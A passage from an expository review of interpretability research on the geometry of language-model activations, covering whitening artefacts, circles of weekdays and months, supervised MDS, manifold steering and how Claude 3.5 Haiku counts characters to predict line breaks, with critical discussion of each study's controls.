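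The cause is a preliminary step called *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction and are as close to perpendicular as possible. In 2,048 dimensions, most pairs of random vectors are almost perpendicular anyway, with cosines that typically differ from zero by 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

A short calculation shows why the right angles follow. Suppose the vectors **a**, **b** and **c** for "spoon", "Tuesday" and "envy" have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, and the vector for this meaningless category is their average, **m** = (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3. The inner product of **m** with **a** is 1/3, and so is the inner product of **m** with itself. So **m** · (**a** − **m**) = 0, which means the category vector is perpendicular to the vector from the category to its member. Simplices arise just as easily, because a handful of points in 2,048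 dimensions almost never lie on a common line or plane.

Golechha and colleagues have shown that these measurements would look the same if Gemma had no hierarchy of concepts, which leaves open whether it has one. The permutation test in the emotion study is stronger evidence because shuffled labels could have matched the ratings as well as the real ones did, but in most of Gemma's layers they matched less well.

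### A checklist

Before trusting a map:

- Look at the range of the original distances. If the largest is only a few per cent above the smallest, find out how much of the difference is measurement error.
- Give the share of the spread that the map keeps, and quote any participation ratio together with the number of items and its maximum, *n* − 1.
- Plot map distance against original distance for every pair, and check the worst pairs by name.
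- Shuffle the labels to test a match with outside data, and say how many layers, distances and settings you tried.
- If the map shows a V, an arch or a horseshoe, repeat it with a distance that doesn't level off.
- If the items have an order, run the same analysis on random walks of the same length.
- If the map shows clusters, vary the number of neighbours and look for the clusters in the original distances.
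- Run the whole procedure on meaningless categories and on an untrained network. Anything that still appears is not a finding about the trained model.

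## Testing whether the points lie on a particular shape

The claim that a model places the months on a circle can turn out to be false, unlike a claim that they lie on some unspecified surface, because the shape is specified in advance. Researchers have made such claims about weekdays, months, colours, years and cities. These claims are hard to test because a flexible enough procedure will find the expected shape even when the points don't lie on it.

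### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA. In GPT-2, one group responded to weekdays, another to months and a third to years of the twentieth century. When the activations rebuilt from each group were projected onto a particular plane, the items lay around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

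Engels and colleagues showed the planes where the circle was clearest, usually those of the second and third axes, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the group responded. Choosing the clearest plane makes it more likely that the points will fall in calendar order by chance, but not likely enough to explain the result for the months. Ignoring direction and starting point, twelve months can be arranged around a circle in almost 20 million orders, compared with 360 for seven weekdays.

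A model's representations can lie on a circle even if the model can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give.

### When similarity gives distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a theory of such shapes. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year with distances counted in days around the calendar. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that this direction changes continuously with the value. The directions then form a *feature manifold* that is connected in the same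 way as the values, so dates form a loop and years form a curve with two ends.

The manifold may still bend and stretch. Mistral's representations of weekdays and months look like circles from above, but Modell and colleagues show that both loops rise and fall along a third axis. Bending may be useful because later layers can compute more functions of the represented value by weighted sums when the curve spans more dimensions.

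To connect distances in the model with distances between the values, they make a second assumption. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance *d* between the values, through some function *g*(*d*²) that falls from 1 as *d* grows. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small *d*, *g*(*d*²) is approximately 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², so

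distance between the vectors ≈ √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*

The factor in front is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many short steps gives a length along the curve proportional to the distance between the values. On a circle of radius 1 with *d* as the angle, *g*(*d*²) is cos *d*, which is about 1 − *d*²/2 for small *d*, so the factor is exactly 1.

The assumption covers only short distances. As values get further apart, cosine similarity can level off or even rise again, so one has to measure distance along the curve through a graph of neighbours, as Isomap does. Modell and colleagues tried this on the dates of the year, using vectors from one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. Cosine similarity was a poor guide to how far apart distant dates were, but path length through the graph correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them.

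The years in GPT-2 gave a less tidy result. Their order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the correlation between path length and distance rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as that from 1900 to 1901. They chose this formula after the untransformed years had failed and tested it on the same hundred years, so it describes those years well but hasn't passed an independent test.

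They also list practical problems. With the text embeddings, simple distances fitted only after the researchers reduced the vectors to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure of their own. Shortcut links can also distort path lengths, as they do in Isomap, so researchers often have to remove those links by hand.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

There are only seven days of the week, so a smooth curve through them is mostly interpolation. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral also represents times between the days by giving it phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The early phrase moved Tuesday's vector towards Monday and the late one towards Wednesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

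Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. The time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekday about as far as the time of day did. The model represented the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

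They then looked for ordinary text that would fill the gaps, using 49,678 excerpts from web pages that each ended in a weekday. The points for each weekday were widely scattered, by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. But swapping the last word of an excerpt for each of the other weekdays showed that the excerpt shifted all seven points together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. They moved the vector towards the centre of the circle, along the radius for one of the two days.

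For weekdays, the evidence supports seven points in calendar order rather than a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues also steered the model around the ring and got a similar result. They point out that weekdays are especially likely to form separate points, and that colours might behave differently.

### Why text produces circles

Circles of months also appear in word2vec, a much simpler model that learns one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this to explain where the circles come from. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities, such models approximately learn the main eigenvectors of the table with entries

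log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry* and find that it describes real text well. With this symmetry, each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. For example, the Gram matrix of the four seasons had the eigenvectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Plotting a sine against a cosine, each with one cycle per year, gives a circle.

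Waves with two, three or more cycles per year add ripples. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with time. In that case, the share of the spread that belongs to the waves with *k* cycles is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²*k*²)

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. However large σ is, the flat circle has at most 61% of the spread, or 63% when there are only twelve items. The ripples have the rest, which would explain why Modell and colleagues saw the months weave along a third axis.

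A sequence with two ends, such as the years, also produces waves. Plotting the first two against each other gives an arch, the same shape as the horseshoe in the voting data and the parabola from random walks. Nearby years occur in similar text, and that is therefore enough to explain a U-shaped curve of years.

The circle remained at moderate numbers of dimensions even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also varies with the season. If "snow" and "harvest" occur with some months more than others, they carry enough information to put the months in order.

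Related work has reached similar conclusions. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prieto and colleagues, who observed cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia. Prieto and colleagues found that nonlinear autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it, learn circles from such correlations by doing roughly what PCA does. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those that relate major and minor chords, and derives the circle of fifths from music theory.

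The proofs cover only simple word models. For large language models, the evidence is that the predicted curves look like the observed ones. But if the explanation is right, any model of word statistics should have a circle of months. This fits with GPT-2, which has one but fails at calendar arithmetic.

### Supervised MDS

PCA shows a circle only if it lies along the directions in which the activations vary most. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the shape instead and look for a projection in which the activations have it. *Supervised MDS* has four steps:

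1. Give each prompt a label, such as its date as a fraction of the year, and use a formula for the shape to compute the ideal distance between every pair of labels.
2. Apply classical MDS to the ideal distances. This gives each prompt a target position, without using the model's activations at all.
3. Find the linear map W that brings the centred activation vectors closest to their targets. If X has one activation vector per row and Y one target per row, then W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹. The term with α, set to 0.1, penalises large entries in W.
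4. Apply W to prompts that played no part in step 3, and compute the stress between their projected distances and the ideal ones.

This is the normalised squared stress from metric MDS, with the ideal distances in place of the measured ones. Repeating the procedure with different formulas for the ideal distance turns the search for a shape into a contest. Tiblias and colleagues entered seven shapes, with δ standing for the difference between two labels:

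| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Logarithmic line | Difference between the logarithms of the labels |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Logarithmic semicircle | The same, using the difference between the logarithms |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ), the straight-line distance across the circle |
| Discrete circle | Number of steps around the circle, the shorter way |
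| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 for all others |

Their prompts described three people in sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and ended with a question whose answer was one of the names. The label was the date, time or duration given for that person. They mainly studied the instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, but also tested the base versions and two larger Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They took activations from every layer at three positions (the date itself, the end of the question and the answer) and always projected them to three dimensions.

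The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column comes from a separate run, with the labels shuffled among the prompts and the winning shape fitted again.

| What varies | Question | Winning shape and stress | A rival and its stress | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle, 0.104 | Line, 0.157 | 0.37 |
| Date | Who did it in a named season? | Clusters, 0.0011 | Circle, 0.0015 | 0.37 |
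| Duration | Whose activity ends first? | Logarithmic line, 0.053 | Line, 0.155 | 0.60 |
| Historical event on the day of birth | Who is oldest? | Semicircle, 0.137 | Line, 0.164 | 0.49 |
| Frequency of a habit | Who does it most often? | Logarithmic line, 0.028 | Line, 0.164 | 0.59 |
| Time of day | Who did it last? | Circle, 0.298 | Discrete circle, 0.320 | 0.37 |
| Time of day | Who does it in a named part of the day? | Clusters, 0.0009 | Circle, 0.0010 | 0.38 |

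The same shapes fit best in nearly all the models, including the larger ones. They are also the shapes one would expect from what the labels mean, with circles for things that repeat and lines for things that don't.

Several of these wins are narrow. In repeated cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three shapes. Tiblias and colleagues then drew 500 random resamples of the data, and the best shape was significantly better than the others for all but one task. But resampling the same prompts makes small differences significant without making them larger. Tiblias and colleagues accept that there may be no single right shape, and suggest that a model could have several valid arrangements at once.

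The time of day barely passes the shuffled-label control, with a stress of 0.30 compared with 0.37 for shuffled labels in Llama, and 0.35 compared with 0.38 in Qwen. Points scattered at random over a sphere of the best size would have a stress of about 0.28 when compared with a circle. Tiblias and colleagues found no organised shape at the end of these questions, although there was a clear circle at the position of the time itself.

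Tiblias and colleagues say that the compression in the logarithmic lines may be an artefact of the durations used in the prompts. These ran from one day to four years, with many short ones and few long ones, so they were already spaced roughly logarithmically.

They also tried prompts about where people live, with latitude and longitude as the label. A sphere fitted best in all three small models, with a stress of 0.10 in Llama. A flat map, a cylinder and distances along the Earth's surface all fitted worse. Surface distances were at a disadvantage because straight-line distances between projected points can't match them exactly, even if the points lie on a perfect sphere. The comparisons with the flat map and the cylinder are therefore more informative.

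### Any shape fits twelve points

A linear map can produce a circle from activations that don't lie on one. Suppose the average vectors of the twelve months, **a**₁ to **a**₁₂, are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Twelve vectors with thousands of coordinates almost always are, since a little noise is enough to make them so. For each month *i* there is then a vector **u**ᵢ whose inner product with **a**ᵢ is 1 and whose inner product with every other month's average is 0. Choose any target positions **y**₁ to **y**₁₂ and define

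W**x** = Σ (**u**ᵢ · **x**) **y**ᵢ

Applying W to **a**₃ leaves only the third term, which is **y**₃, and the other months work the same way. W therefore maps all twelve averages exactly to their targets, whether the targets form a circle, a line or any other shape.

Three vectors are enough to show this. Let January be (1, 0, 0), February (1, 1, 0) and March (1, 1, 1). Adding each vector's coordinates gives 1, 2 and 3, which puts the months on a line in calendar order. Multiplying the coordinates by 2, 1 and −2 before adding them gives 2, 3 and 1, which puts March first, then January, then February. Both orders fit perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either one.

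The results of Tiblias and colleagues show the same effect. One of their tasks, about who did something in a warm or a cold month, had only two labels. Six of the seven shapes had exactly the same stress, and the seventh, the circle, was unusable because it put both labels in the same place. They recognise that two groups fit any shape and exclude this task from their conclusions.

Four groups also fit almost any shape. For the seasons in Llama-3.2-3B, the stress was 0.0011 for clusters, 0.0014 for a semicircle, 0.0015 for a circle and 0.0018 for a line, all nearly perfect fits. The discrete circle fitted much worse, with a stress of 0.054. This poor fit is not evidence about the model, because the discrete circle's ideal distances are the step counts from the four-seasons example, whose classical map has a stress of 0.057 even without noise.

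The small advantage of clusters over a line may also come from the method. If the points in each group scatter equally on every axis relative to the spread of the groups, the stress for four equally common groups is proportional to 1/4 + 3/(4*D*), where *D* is the number of dimensions the shape fills. Four equidistant clusters form a tetrahedron, which fills three dimensions, so their stress would be 0.5 times that of a line, compared with the reported ratio of 0.59.

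The season questions also ended with phrases such as "in spring is", and the right person's season is always the one the question names. The clusters at the end of the question may therefore show only that the model's vector still reflects a word it has just processed. Tiblias and colleagues interpret the change from a circle of dates to clusters of seasons as the model reshaping its representation to suit the question. Supporting that interpretation would require prompts with no season named near the end, sorted by season for both questions, and clusters that appear only when the season matters.

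The dates are a harder test because there are 365 of them, but each fit still used at most 500 activation vectors with more than 2,000 coordinates each. Without the penalty, W could have sent every training prompt exactly to its target on any shape. The held-out prompts guard against this overfitting, but Tiblias and colleagues describe splitting the data only by prompt, not by date. With 450 training prompts, a held-out date has about a 70% chance of also being in the training set, and its month is almost certain to be there. A map that has learned where to put each month will therefore do well on the held-out prompts, whatever the shape.

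Shuffling the labels doesn't address this problem. It assigns unrelated targets to two prompts about 16 January. A map can still fit both in training by using other differences between the prompts, but those differences don't help it predict the shuffled targets of held-out prompts, so the held-out stress goes up. The control shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not how they arrange the label's values.

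The ranking of the shapes is still somewhat informative. To produce a shape that the activations don't have, W must amplify directions in which the labels differ only slightly, which also amplifies noise. The penalty discourages such a map, and the noise raises its held-out stress. The circle's stress of 0.104, against 0.157 for the line, is therefore some evidence that the circle lies along stronger directions, as Karkada and colleagues would predict. The stress of 0.63 for clusters of dates isn't evidence about the activations, because three dimensions have room for only four equidistant groups and 365 dates could never have fitted.

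A better control would scramble the values instead of the prompts. Every prompt about January might get August's place on the circle, every prompt about February might get May's, and so on. Prompts with the same date would still share a target, so the scrambled circle would be just as easy to fit if the averages could lie anywhere. If the calendar order fits much better than a few hundred scrambled orders, the order is in the activations.

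Holding out entire months would be an even stricter test. If the twelve averages were all equally far apart, with no circle in them, the smallest map that fits eleven of them perfectly would put the twelfth at the average of the other eleven targets, almost at the centre of the circle. If the averages lie on a flat circle, the map puts the twelfth exactly in its place. To distinguish a circle from a line, one could leave out December and January and check whether the map puts them next to each other. The city prompts may come closest to holding out entire categories, since many of the held-out cities were probably absent from the training set.

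Restricting the map also helps. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting their circles, which left five adjustable numbers for each output coordinate. Such a map can generally place five items anywhere, so the restriction is substantial for twelve months but weak for seven weekdays. Their original circles don't have this problem, because PCA found them without using the calendar order.

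### Noise, accuracy and the fitted shape

Tiblias and colleagues also give two reasons to think that models rely on these shapes. In one experiment, they added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B's first-layer activations at the position of the date or time, but only within the few dimensions that supervised MDS had found. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when they disturbed only two dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen subspaces had no detectable effect until the subspaces had about 100 dimensions. The effect was weaker in later layers, possibly because the information had already spread to other positions.

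This is good evidence that the model needs the information in those dimensions, but not that the months lie on that particular shape. Fitting the months to a line or in alphabetical order would also select dimensions in which they differ, and adding noise there would also make the model confuse them. Comparing the results with those for the subspaces of the shapes that fit less well would have been more informative than comparing them with those for random subspaces.

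Tiblias and colleagues also argue that models with better-fitting shapes answer more questions correctly. The rank correlation between fit and accuracy was 0.513 (p = 0.017), but only among the three Llama models that did better than chance. For the three small models in the main analysis, it was −0.034. They suggest that most models organise the information well but some fail to use it when they answer.

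The positive correlation may also come from differences between the tasks. Season questions have only four labels, whose points fit almost any shape, and they were among the easier questions for the Llama models. Duration questions had a worse fit and were harder. Combining the two tasks produces a correlation even if, within each task, a better fit makes no difference to the answers. Comparing many models on a single task would avoid this.

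## Testing whether the model uses the shape

Finding a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2, for example, arranges the months in a circle in its activations but can't do calendar arithmetic. To test whether a model uses a shape, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the shape.

### Removing, copying and moving

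The simplest intervention removes information by setting the activations to zero along certain directions or adding noise there. If the model's answers get worse, as they did when Tiblias and colleagues added noise, the model depends on something in those directions, though not necessarily the shape.

A more precise intervention copies part of an activation vector from one prompt into another, such as from a question about October into the same question about April. If the model then gives the answer for October, the copied part carries the month. But the copied values always belong to real months, so this doesn't test how the months are arranged.

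To test whether a model uses the supposed shape, researchers move an activation vector gradually along it, a form of *steering*. If the model relies on a ring of weekdays, moving the vector along the ring from Monday to Thursday should change the model's answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday.

### Curves through activations and outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues ran this test in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of question, about weekdays ("What day is two days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They took the activation vector at the last position of each prompt, in layer 28 of 32, and proceeded as follows:

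1. Reduce the vectors to 64 dimensions with PCA.
2. Average the vectors of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one point per answer.
3. Fit a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these points. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.
4. Do the same for the outputs. Average the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer, with one extra entry for all other words, take square roots so that distances become Hellinger distances, and fit a spline through the results.

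The outputs for weekdays also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between activations:

| Questions | Correlation for distances along the activation curve | Correlation for straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
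| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Much of the high correlation between distances along the curves may come from the procedure. If the activations for all the ages were equally far apart, they would have no order, but a curve that visited them in numerical order would still take steps of about the same length, so the distance along it from 30 to 40 would be about ten steps. The same would be true of a curve through equally distant outputs. The distances along the two curves would therefore correlate almost perfectly, while the straight-line distances could not correlate with anything because they would all be equal.

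The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, they used each point's angle in the plane of the first two principal components, so the activations at least had to contain a ring. But most of the positions used in the weekday correlation were interpolated, because the researchers added four between each pair of days to the seven averages.

### Why a straight path skips days

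Wurgaft and colleagues next steered the model from each answer to another in 50 steps, averaging the outputs over 16 prompts. Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order. Steering along a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation", and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

A flat circle alone wouldn't make a straight path from Monday to Thursday skip the days in between. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and later layers score each day by the inner product of its position with the current vector, then the vector halfway along the path is only 0.22 from the centre. Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20 there, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. The answer would be vague, but Tuesday and Wednesday would still score slightly higher.

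Suppose each day also has its own component, with squared length *s*, at right angles to the circle and to the other days' components. The halfway point contains half of Monday's component and half of Thursday's, but none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's, so the scores for Monday and Thursday each increase by *s*/2. Once *s* exceeds about 0.3, neither Tuesday nor Wednesday scores highest anywhere on the line, and the answer jumps from Monday to Thursday.

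Skipping is therefore a sign that the days extend beyond a flat circle, but seven equally distant points with no ring would also produce it. The model would be expected to answer "Tuesday" partway along the curved path, because the path runs through Tuesday's average vector. A curve through the days in a scrambled order would presumably produce them in that order. As with supervised MDS, a stricter test would compare the calendar order with many scrambled ones.

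*PersonaManifold* (2026) steers a language model between personas and finds that the curved and straight paths nearly coincide for some pairs, so following the curve makes little difference. These pairs can be identified in advance because their ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is close to 1.

### Which path gives more natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the steered outputs were from outputs that the model produces on its own. For each of the 50 positions, they found the nearest point on the output curve and computed

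−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where *p* is the steered output and *q* the nearest point. This is zero if the two are identical and grows as they overlap less. The sum over all positions was about 2.8 times as high for the straight path as for the curve.

However, the two paths also differed in how much of the activation vector they replaced. The researchers changed only the 64 PCA dimensions of each prompt's vector on the curved path, but they replaced all 4,096 coordinates on the straight path, which also erased whatever else the vector contained about the prompt. This may explain some of the difference in results between the paths.

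Oozeer, Raval and colleagues repeated the four tasks in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, using the version of the model trained to follow instructions. They restricted both paths to 64 dimensions, and the difference almost disappeared. (The totals are comparable only within a study.)

| Questions | Curve, Wurgaft and colleagues | Straight line, same study | Curve, Oozeer and colleagues | Straight line, same study |
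|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.208 | 0.188 |

The second study doesn't clearly refute the first, because neither path steered its model well on the weekday questions. A weekday was the most likely next word at only 4 to 5% of positions, and the intended day ranked first at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs. The results for months and ages are more informative, because both paths reached the intended answer every time. In those tests, the straight line gave slightly more natural outputs. Settling the question would require comparing the two paths in the original model, with both replacing the same coordinates.

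Oozeer and colleagues also tested a third path, which they found by using the model's outputs to learn a measure of distance. When the items were months, the outputs along this path were more than twice as natural as those along the other two, but it passed through only half of the months in between. A low total therefore doesn't show that a path follows the order of the items. This path again replaced all 4,096 coordinates, which the researchers warn makes the comparison uneven.

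*FishBack* (2026) objects on more theoretical grounds that Wurgaft and colleagues fit their curve to data, so it is not guaranteed to be the best path for changing the output. *FishBack* instead derives its steering paths from the model's own equations.

### Working back from the outputs

For the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, such as the one from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line between the two averages and could change 32 of the 64 dimensions. They then scored how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, with 1 meaning exactly on the curve. The scores were 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

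This is better evidence than the forward test, because the search aimed only at the outputs and didn't use the location of the activation curve. But for all tasks except weekdays, the researchers helped the search by penalising paths whose vectors had unusual lengths, to keep it out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". So later layers can apparently produce similar outputs from activations far from the curve where the model's activations normally lie.

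### Grids and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces using a task in which the model learns an arrangement from the prompt alone. They placed arbitrary words such as "film" and "rain" on a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it. After enough steps, the model predicts words that are next to the current one on the grid, and its activations form a bent version of the grid. Moving along one direction of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, and moving along the other direction did the reverse. This result is harder to dismiss than the weekday result, because separate control of rows and columns is a property of the grid. However, the researchers used each word's true grid position to fit the surface.

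They also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley. The activations for different car positions form a curve that almost closes on itself, so positions far apart in the valley can have similar activations. Steering along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars, followed by a jump to the final position.

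The frames are good evidence, but the numbers for this task are not. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers computed the "output" from how far an activation vector was from points on the activation curve, rather than using the predicted frame, so the two curves were bound to match. The reverse test for the video network used the same computed output, so the search was bound to end up near the activation curve.

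All these curves pass through averages, which can hide other structure. When the researchers sorted the weekday questions for the larger Llama 3.1 70B by the number to add, from 1 to 20, the averages formed a stack of circles, roughly a curved cylinder, with the model's answers less certain for larger numbers. A single circle of averages leaves out this second direction. Wurgaft and colleagues note that their tasks are unusually simple because the answers are the items on the map and have a known order. They haven't tested whether the method works for tendencies such as refusing requests or flattering the user.

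### A circle of months and a sum in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't use the circle of months to do calendar arithmetic. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model doesn't start at August and rotate halfway around the circle. It answered 82% of the month questions and 92% of the weekday questions correctly when the number to add was no more than one full cycle. Feucht, Haklay and their ten colleagues on this paper also all worked on the manifold-steering study.

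To find where the calculation happens, the researchers searched for a few directions in the activations whose contents they could swap between prompts. For example, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and checked whether the model answered "December". Just before the final step of layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time. After that step, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked almost every time. The model therefore combines the month and the number in layer 18. However, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at that position until layers 22 to 25.

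They then copied activations from month questions into ordinary sums. August is the eighth month, so the total for "six months after August" is 14, and copying from that question made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the total, or the total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Questions with totals of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though the answer to both is September. On a circle of months, 9 and 21 are the same point, so the model can't have been using that circle at this stage. Copying also worked in the other direction, where activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February".

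The model does use circles for this sum, but they represent ordinary numbers. One has a period of 10, so 4 and 14 are at the same place on it, and another has a period of 2 and separates odd from even. Others have periods of 5, 20, 50 and 100, and together the circles identify the total. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Switching these off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%.

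They also steered the answers by changing positions on these circles, but had to multiply the normal radius by ten. That puts the activations far outside their usual range, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. The swaps are stronger evidence because they copy values from real prompts.

These results also limit what steering at layer 28 can show. By that layer, the model has worked out the answer and placed it on the circle of months. Moving the answer to another month changes the output, which shows that later layers use its position on the circle, but not that the model reached the answer by going around the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that count forwards, and they leave open how the model converts 14 to February.

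### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed evidence that a model calculates with a curved shape comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts where lines end. Much of the text that language models learn from has a fixed line width, as in old emails and court rulings. To predict the end of a line in such text, a model has to estimate how many characters are left and whether the next word fits.

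They wrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions covered 95% of their variation. A weighted sum of the activations predicts the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, so this simple test alone would have missed the curve and might have suggested that the model stores the counts along a straight line.

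Gurnee and colleagues show that similar twists appear whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions, so the twists alone aren't evidence that the model uses the curve. They therefore looked at what the model's weights do to the curve.

The relevant weights belong to *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. A head multiplies the vectors at the current and earlier positions by learned matrices, then takes the most information from the earlier positions whose resulting vectors have the largest inner products with the current one. Here, the vector at the current position represents the character count, and the vectors at earlier line breaks represent the widths of the lines they ended.

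If counts and widths lay on a straight line, the inner product would multiply them. A count of 40 and a width of 50 would give 2,000, while 90 and 100 would give 9,000, though ten characters remain in both cases. On a circle, a head can rotate the counts forward by ten characters before comparing them with the widths. The inner product then peaks when ten characters remain, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar on the twisting curve. Each head's matrices line up each count with a slightly larger width, which a random head in the same layer doesn't do. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together cover the whole range. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words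 that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, a position that needed a line break scored higher on this boundary than one that didn't.

Two interventions support the account. First, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain the curve. This had a large effect only on predictions of line breaks, which suggests that the removal didn't simply damage the model. Second, they took a prompt that stopped 42 characters into a line of about 50, where the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so the model normally predicts a line break. In the six dimensions, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

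Copying in averages has the same weakness as in the weekday study, because there may be no real prompt that produces exactly that vector. But Gurnee and colleagues also made a prediction they could test by changing only the text. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the last line break. In listings of code changes, they also attend to the symbols "@@", after which a new count can start. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt should therefore disturb the count, even if the line stays the same length.

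It did, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that strongly disrupted the prediction came mostly from computer code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

Gurnee and colleagues still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Their early attempts to find the curve failed because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the right quantities with a learned dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder, and only then knew which averages of the activations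 to map.

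## What a low-dimensional map leaves out

A map keeps the differences that contribute most to the distances between items. These may not be the differences that affect the network's output most, because a later layer can amplify a small difference or discard a large one.

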